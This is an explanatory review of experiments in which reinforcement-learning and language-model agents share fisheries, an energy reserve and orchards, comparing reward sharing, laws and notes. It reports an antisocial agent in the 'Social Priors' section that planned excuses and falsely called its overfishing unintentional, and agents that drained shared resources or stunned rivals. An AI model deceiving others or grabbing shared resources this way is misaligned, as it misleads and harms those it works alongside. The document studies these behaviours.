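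The beam probably explains much of the difference from Commons Harvest. In Altmann and colleagues' version, a hit puts an agent out of action for 25 steps of a 250-step episode, so ten well-timed hits would keep it out for the whole episode. In a software port of Commons Harvest, an agent returns after only 4 steps (meltingpot-pz, *Commons Harvest*). If the same delay applied in the group-size experiment, keeping a rival out for all 2,000 steps would have taken about 500 hits.

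The payoffs also suggest that a lone defector gains mainly by getting rid of its rival. At 0.9 per step, it collects well over 200 apples in an episode, which would hardly be possible if it had killed the trees. Two defectors collect about 35 between them. Because defectors both stun their rivals and pick without restraint, the table can't show whether two agents without a beam would over-harvest.

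The two studies also measured different things. Altmann and colleagues compared the payoffs of two fixed kinds of behaviour, which is evidence about whether one dominates the other. The group-size experiment showed what agents did after learning to harvest well alone. Two such agents might keep conserving the trees for a long time even if each could gain by attacking the other.

This pair earns more in total when one defects and the other cooperates (0.89 per step) than when both cooperate (0.6). If they shared all rewards equally, each would get 0.445 when one shut the other out, compared with 0.3 when both cooperated. Sharing would therefore give them a reason to leave the orchard to a single harvester. This game isn't a social dilemma by Willis and colleagues' definition, which requires that an agent's cooperation always raises the group's total.

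Altmann and colleagues propose a different kind of transfer, called DRIVE. When an agent does at least as well as it expected, it sends its reward to nearby agents. Each neighbor replies with its own average reward minus the reward it was sent. With two agents, the first adds this difference to its reward and the second subtracts it from its own. If one agent keeps exploiting the other, this swaps their payoffs, so the defector gets −0.01 and its victim gets 0.9. Cooperating is then the better choice in both columns of the table.

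In a twelve-agent version of Harvest, DRIVE and a similar method with fixed incentives sustained the apple supply longer than the other methods tested, including the 2018 inequality penalties. However, the exchange of rewards depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly.

### Individual and common reward in SocialJax

*SocialJax* tested reward exchange with seven agents on three maps of Commons Harvest. The open map has no interior walls, and the closed map has the two single-entrance rooms described earlier. On the partnership map, each room has two entrances, so defending a room takes two agents. The agents again learned with PPO, but they shared one neural network. The table gives the mean return.

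| Share each agent keeps | Open | Closed | Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (individual reward) | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| 0.40 | 70 | 191 | 136 |
| 0.25 | 283 | 311 | 292 |
| 0.18 | 393 | 323 | 328 |
| 0.14 (common reward) | 420 | 338 | 342 |

On the open map, agents that kept 40% of their rewards did hardly better than agents that kept everything, but the return quadrupled when they kept 25%. The earlier estimate of 29% to 33% lies between these two shares, so the studies roughly agree on how much sharing it takes to stop the collapse.

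The studies agree less on how much sharing gives the best result. The SocialJax researchers looked for the least sharing that achieved at least 95% of the best return. On the two maps with rooms, agents could keep 18% of their own rewards, but on the open map they needed a common reward. The researchers attribute this difference to restraint being harder without walls. Walls do seem to have helped agents that shared less, since those that kept 40% earned 191 on the closed map and 70 on the open one.

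Agents with individual rewards left an average of about one apple on the open map, compared with 24 for agents with a common reward. Leaving more apples on the trees didn't always mean a better harvest. Agents trained with an added motive to favour the others' rewards over their own left about 38 apples but earned only 255, because they sometimes left apples for others to pick.

The two studies differ on whether over-use is the dominant strategy. In the earlier Schelling diagram for Commons Harvest, an agent always did better by over-using the orchard. In the SocialJax diagrams, an agent did better by over-using if some of the others did, but by cooperating if all the others cooperated, as on the fragile lake. On the open map, a single over-user was enough to do severe damage, because it took the last apple in a patch. Severe damage on the closed map required more than one over-user, because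 an agent that had stripped one room still had to find its way into the other.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of restrained agents. The SocialJax researchers took theirs from training with a common reward, while the earlier diagram used agents trained at the self-interest level, which kept more of their own rewards. The regrowth rates may also have differed. In SocialJax, an apple with one neighbour has a 0.001 chance of regrowing per step, but the port's documentation gives 0.0025 for the open map. At the higher rate, a patch picked down to its last apple would recover much faster, and over-use would do less harm to the agent responsible. As in the token game, whether over-use is dominant seems to depend on the details of the comparison.

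### The cost of a common reward

A common reward removes the conflict between an agent's interest and the group's, but it makes learning harder. If seven agents all pick the same number of apples, only 14% of an agent's reward comes from its own picking, compared with 29% at the self-interest level. The rest depends on what the other six do, so it is harder for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped. An agent can also do nothing and still receive as much as everyone else.

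In the SocialJax results for Cleanup, agents earned nothing with individual rewards, 970 with a common reward, and 1,780 when they kept 25% of their own rewards and shared the rest. Some sharing also lets an agent specialise. In one recording from the earlier study, an agent cleaned the river full-time and picked no apples, but received a share of the reward from everyone else's apples.

In Commons Harvest, the drawback of sharing reward is harder to see. A common reward gave the highest return on all three SocialJax maps. In the earlier study, agents that started from what they had learned by training alone did best at the self-interest level, but among the agents recovering from over-use, the differences below a share of 0.33 were too small to mean much. Idle agents may matter less in Commons Harvest than in Cleanup, because the trees need no work and one agent harvesting alone collected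 more than seven did together.

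## Language-model agents sharing a fishery, an energy reserve and an orchard

The agents in the earlier experiments started with no knowledge of fish or apples, and rewards shaped their policies over thousands of episodes. Large language models instead get their internal numbers, called weights, from training on huge amounts of text before the game begins, and in the experiments below those weights stay fixed. Researchers describe the game in words, and the model replies with a choice. Because emptying a lake doesn't change its weights, the model can adapt only through text, such as its own reasoning before a choice, messages from other agents, or notes it reads again later.

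A language model's goal in the game is given as text, usually an instruction to do well for itself. But it has probably come across overfishing in its training, so it could hold back from the start, whereas a Q-learner would first have to deplete the lake many times.

### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents running on the same model share a lake for up to twelve months. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses a catch, and then all the catches become public and the agents talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery has collapsed. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories that pollute a river.

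The group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, which gives each agent 120 tons over the year. If the agents take everything in the first month, they get 20 tons each and nothing after that.

An agent's best choice here depends on what the others do, so over-fishing isn't a dominant choice. Suppose the other four agents stick to 10 tons each whatever happens. If this agent takes one extra ton, the lake is 2 tons short the next month, and the agent has to give up 2 tons of its own catch to refill it. It therefore does best to hold back until the final month. But if the others take as much as they can, the fish it leaves won't be preserved. As on the fragile lake, an agent should hold back if it can trust the others to do so, and talking could plausibly help build that trust.

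Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models. The best was GPT-4o, which kept the resource going for all twelve months in 8 of its 15 runs (53%). Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Most of the other models emptied the resource in the first month, before the agents had a chance to talk.

These were leading models in 2024, so the scores are dated, but the reasons for failure are still worth knowing. Piatti and colleagues also asked each model, on its own, how much it would harvest. No model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Performance on this question correlated very strongly with how long the resource lasted in the simulation (R² = 0.92). Many of the collapses therefore seem to result more from bad planning than from greed.

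The researchers then tried a technique based on "universalization", the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory to warn it that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, groups survived four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units.

However, the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, worked out for the current state of the lake, so an agent could do better by copying that number without any moral reasoning. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses GovSim to study coordination without communication, calls the sentence a hint and removes it.

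Talk made a difference too. Without it, the four most successful models over-used the resource by about 22% more.

### The same lake a year later

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment and added newer models. They ran each setting three times. The table gives the average number of months the lake lasted and the average catch per agent.

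| Model | Months, without the hint | Tons per agent | Months, with the hint | Tons per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 120 | 12 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 119 | 12 | 120 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 71 | 12 | 116 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 20 | 12 | 120 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 23 | 12 | 74 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 23 | 12 | 66 |

GPT-4o kept the lake's fish from dying out partly by catching far too few. The hint made GPT-4o fish more and GPT-4o-mini fish less, and both ended up close to the best possible catch. Knowing the right amount to catch explains both changes, whereas moral concern for the group would explain why GPT-4o-mini fished less but hardly why GPT-4o fished more.

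Curvo and colleagues also wrote a version with the same mathematical structure in which housemates must remove accumulating trash. Nearly every model succeeded, including GPT-4o-mini and both Llama models in the table. The researchers suggest that loss aversion explains this, and note that agents sometimes discussed taking turns, perhaps because people often divide chores that way. A Q-learner would behave the same whether its designers called a square an apple or a bag of trash, but a language model has learned associations with those words. A good score in a fishery is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would share, for example, computing time.

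### One greedy agent among four

A group that manages its lake well may struggle when a selfish newcomer joins. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents establish their habits for three months, then added a fifth told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted all year fell from 53% to 33%. In one successful run, the newcomer caught a lot at first, then cut back after the others talked to it.

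Curvo and colleagues got a similar result by mixing models. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it over-fished in the first month but then agreed to a limit of 10 tons, and the fish stock lasted all year in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, the stock lasted all year in only one run in three. With three or four GPT-4o-mini agents, it collapsed almost immediately. Agents can't talk until after the first harvest, so persuasion comes too late if enough of them start by over-fishing.

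Persuasion also depends on agents responding to it. *Social Priors* (2026) trained a model to be antisocial before the game and placed one copy among four ordinary agents that could sustain a fishery without it. No group with the antisocial agent reached month 12. In one run, the agent planned its excuses before it fished, assured the others that its overfishing was "unintentional and not a pattern", and overfished again the next month. The other agents could talk to it but could not fine it.

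### Agents that write their own laws

People did best in the token game when they could both talk and enforce agreements. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave language models something similar. Between harvests, agents could write laws as short computer programs, for example to limit catches or redistribute savings. Software tested each proposal, and it took effect if a majority voted for it.

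The fishery also became harsher. Each of the five agents needs 7 tons a month. An agent that catches less has to use its savings. If these run out, it leaves the game for good. In the easiest version, the lake can yield 50 tons a month, more than the 35 the group needs.

The table shows how eight models did in that version without laws. There were five runs per model.

| Model | Runs in which the fishery lasted 12 months | Runs in which it also lasted and nobody starved | Share of the maximum catch |
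|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 4 | 61% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 88% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4 | 3 | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 92% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 3 | 56% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 0 | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 22% |

These scores aren't directly comparable with GovSim's, because agents here need 7 tons, which gives them a reason to fish that the 2024 agents didn't have. Most of the models are also small versions or a generation behind the best models of late 2026. Still, the fishery lasted in 29 of 40 runs, so collapse is no longer the usual result when fish are plentiful and agents can talk.

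Two of the successes are less impressive than they look. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups caught exactly 70% of the maximum in every run, an average of 7 tons per agent per month, with no inequality. They seem to have taken what they needed to survive and left the rest. Mistral Large 3's groups never took more than the lake could replace, but some agents starved even though the lake could have fed all five, and on average only 1.6 were left at the end.

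With laws, the share of runs that lasted without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75%. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the study's six comparisons.

Laws barely helped when fish were scarce. In the hardest version of the fishery, the lake's capacity falls to 56 tons, so it can yield only 28 a month, enough for four agents. No run lasted without starvation when there were no laws, and only one in 40 did with them. Agents often proposed to remove members, which could have saved the others. But across all three versions, only 1.6% of these proposals passed when the ballot named who would go.

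Extra reasoning raised the success rate in the hardest version to 27.5%, and all of these successes involved a smaller group. A shared treasury of 100 units had the same effect with hardly any agents removed. Once capacity reaches its minimum, the group is short of 7 tons a month, so the treasury could have covered the shortfall for the whole game. But the agents had to pass a law to use it, and most runs still failed.

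### An energy reserve without conversation

In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' energy experiment, four copies of one model each ran a household with solar power. Each household had 7.25 kWh of surplus electricity by day and needed 10 kWh at night, so it was 2.75 kWh short. It could store its surplus in its own battery or give some to a shared reserve. At night it could switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand, and then draw on its battery and the reserve. If the reserve ran out, the household had to buy expensive power from the grid. The agents couldn't talk, make rules or see what any other agent had taken.

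The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and refills like a fish population, fastest when it is half full. If it contains $S$ and has a capacity of $K$, it gains

$$rS\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\right)$$

each day, which reaches a maximum of $rK/4$. The four households together are short of 11 kWh a night. The researchers varied $r$ so that this demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the maximum. Heavy use also wears the reserve down a little.

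Each agent was told to keep its own electricity on throughout the run. The agents were warned that drawing the reserve down heavily would reduce its capacity for everyone, but they weren't asked to protect it. They saw only the current state of the reserve and their own household, and had no notes or history, so they couldn't learn from earlier rounds.

All three model families kept the reserve healthy when demand was no higher than peak renewal, but drained it when demand was higher. With demand at 1.2 times peak renewal, the reserve was effectively empty at some point in the 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs with low reasoning effort.

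The agents could have avoided this with a small cut in electricity use. At that level the reserve can replace 9.17 kWh a night, which is 1.83 less than the households' combined shortfall. If each household had switched off about 0.46 of its 3 flexible kWh, demand would have matched renewal. Instead, the groups bought nearly all of their grid power in the second half of the run, after they had drained the reserve.

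### What a selfish household would do

The researchers calculated two benchmarks to judge whether self-interest explains the depletion. In the first, a planner chooses one policy for all four households to maximise their combined benefit. In the second, each household chooses the policy that is best for itself given what the others do, and the researchers search for an approximate equilibrium. Both benchmarks allow only simple policies, in which a household always gives, switches off and requests the same fractions.

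The table compares the models with the selfish benchmark at three discount factors. The figures are reserve gaps, which measure how far below half full the reserve was on average. A gap of 0 means the reserve was never less than half full, and 1 means it was always empty.

| | Demand 0.8 × peak renewal | 1.0 × | 1.1 × | 1.2 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
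| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Selfish benchmark, discount factor 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Selfish benchmark, discount factor 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Selfish benchmark, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rough calculation for the right-hand column shows why a small change in the discount factor matters so much. Suppose three households each switch off their 0.46 kWh, and the fourth is deciding whether to do the same. The benchmark counts 1 kWh from the grid as a loss of 1 and 1 kWh switched off as a loss of 0.5, so the fourth household loses 0.23 a night if it switches off its share. If it doesn't, the reserve runs out after a little more than 30 nights. From then on, the household has to switch off all 2.75 kWh of its shortfall and loses about 1.4 a night.

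In today's terms, with a discount factor of 0.95, the household saves about 3.7 by not cutting back and loses about 4.2 once the reserve is empty, so it should cut back even if it cares only about itself. With a discount factor of 0.90, it still saves 2.2, but the loss is discounted to only about 0.4, so a household that cares only about itself should let the reserve run down.

The planner preserves the reserve even at 0.90. If all four households cut back, each loses about 2.3. If none does, the reserve runs out in about two weeks and each loses about 3.1.

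Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion, because selfish households would have kept the reserve if they were patient enough. They say the models behave "like impatient optimisers", but specify that this describes the reserve's path, not a discount factor inside any model.

Grok's behavior can be described more simply as that of a household that stores all of its own surplus, never switches anything off and requests whatever it still lacks from the reserve. At the highest scarcity in the table, four such households would request 1.11 times peak renewal over the first twelve rounds, and the reserve's equations give a gap of about 0.58. Both figures match Grok's.

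The researchers also ran a version in which the reserve grew faster and demand was higher, but still 1.2 times peak renewal. The impatient selfish benchmark, at 0.90, has a gap of only 0.19 in this version, while Grok's was 0.72. Households that just met each night's demand would produce a gap of about 0.71, so Grok's agents seem not to have traded the present against the future at all. GPT and Gemini did better in the main experiment, but their gaps of 0.63 here were also much larger than the impatient benchmark's.

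The benchmarks also assume that the game goes on forever, whereas the runs stopped after 24 rounds, which the agents didn't know. A selfish household that knew this and trusted the other three to cut back would have had no reason to do the same, because the reserve would have outlasted the run anyway.

At the highest scarcity, high reasoning effort reduced Gemini's gap from 0.46 to 0.10 but didn't significantly change the gap for the other two model families, GPT and Grok. The researchers can't tell whether the agents planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refills or failed to coordinate. Gemini's improvement suggests that poor planning was at least part of its problem, since its agents still had no way to coordinate.

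### An orchard with notes

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, tested newer models in an orchard called OpenHarvest, a version of Commons Harvest for five agents. Apples come in five colours and ripen in three stages. Hidden rules determine which stage is worth most for each colour and how fast a tree regrows after an agent picks from it. The rules and the map stay the same for five trials of up to 400 steps each, so agents can apply what they learn in one trial to later ones.

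Each agent's instructions state that a patch picked bare yields nothing more for the rest of the trial, and that only the agent's own points count. Agents can't talk to each other, but they can fire a beam that puts another agent out of action for 12 steps.

The software keeps a record of what each agent has discovered about the apples. The agent can also write notes about how to play. After each trial, the agent condenses its notes into a short list of lessons, which it sees in the next trial.

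The researchers tested eight models, each in teams of five identical agents. Every team used up its whole orchard in every trial. Seven of the eight models stripped it early and didn't improve with practice. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard productive for much longer and earned the most, averaging 13.5 points per agent per trial. GPT-6-Sol earned 10.2, and the other six earned between 8.3 and 9.3.

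Restraint explains only part of this lead. Claude's agents earned 0.84 points per apple, compared with 0.61 to 0.73 for the other models, because they were better at picking apples at the most valuable stage. Dividing points by points per apple gives about 16 apples for each Claude agent and about 14 for each of the other agents. A team that sustained its orchard for the full 400 steps could presumably have picked many more.

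### Restraint unlearned

Claude's orchards lasted longest in the second trial and didn't last as long in later trials. The agents' notes suggest why. After the first trial, one agent wrote that it and another had picked a patch bare, and drew the lesson "Never take the last 3 of a patch." From the third trial on, almost all of the agents wrote that holding back wasn't worthwhile because others stripped the patches anyway. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

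The five competing agents were copies of the same model. All of them would have done better if they had kept to the earlier lesson, but none could promise the others to do so or find out what the others had written. Similarly, a Q-learner's estimate of the value of sparing an apple falls when other agents keep taking the apples it spares. The 2017 agents took about 900 episodes to go from plenty to depletion, while Claude's agents gave up much of their restraint within a few trials and could explain why.

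This result rests on very little data. Each model played only three orchards, and only one model showed enough restraint at first for a decline to be visible. Another possible explanation for the shorter lifetimes is that agents became faster at harvesting, as the 2017 agents did, because they kept learning which apples were valuable throughout the five trials. The notes support the first explanation, but a better test would be to erase the lessons about other agents between trials and keep the record of what the apples are worth.

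Whether the later lesson was correct depends on what the other agents would have done. Guo and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram by instructing some copies of GPT-6-Luna to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. The self-interested agents earned more regardless of how many of the others were cooperative. Self-interest was therefore the dominant choice, but the diagram compares instructions, and an agent told to care about the group may still pick the last apple in a patch. In the *SocialJax* diagrams, which compared trained policies, an agent did better by cooperating when all the others did.

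The researchers also put Claude Opus 5.5 in a team with one agent from each of four other models. This team stripped the orchard as fast as teams made up only of the other models, and Claude's return fell to their level. Claude still picked apples at the right stage but no longer left them to regrow. In its notes, it advised itself to "Eat fast" and wrote that its rivals got most of the apples it spared.

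The same model didn't give up on cooperation in OpenCleanup, a version of the river-cleaning game Cleanup. It noticed that another agent never cleaned, but kept cleaning anyway and harvested considerably less as a result. The mixed team collected more apples than any team of identical agents except the all-Claude team. One agent's cleaning produces apples even if nobody else helps, whereas in the orchard the other four agents can still pick any apple that one agent spares.

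In one of the mixed orchards, Claude's agent also tried to protect the trees by force. It identified the rival stripping the most patches and wrote that one or two hits hadn't stopped it. A hit keeps a rival out for only 12 of a trial's 400 steps, so keeping that rival out for a whole trial would have taken about 33 well-timed hits.
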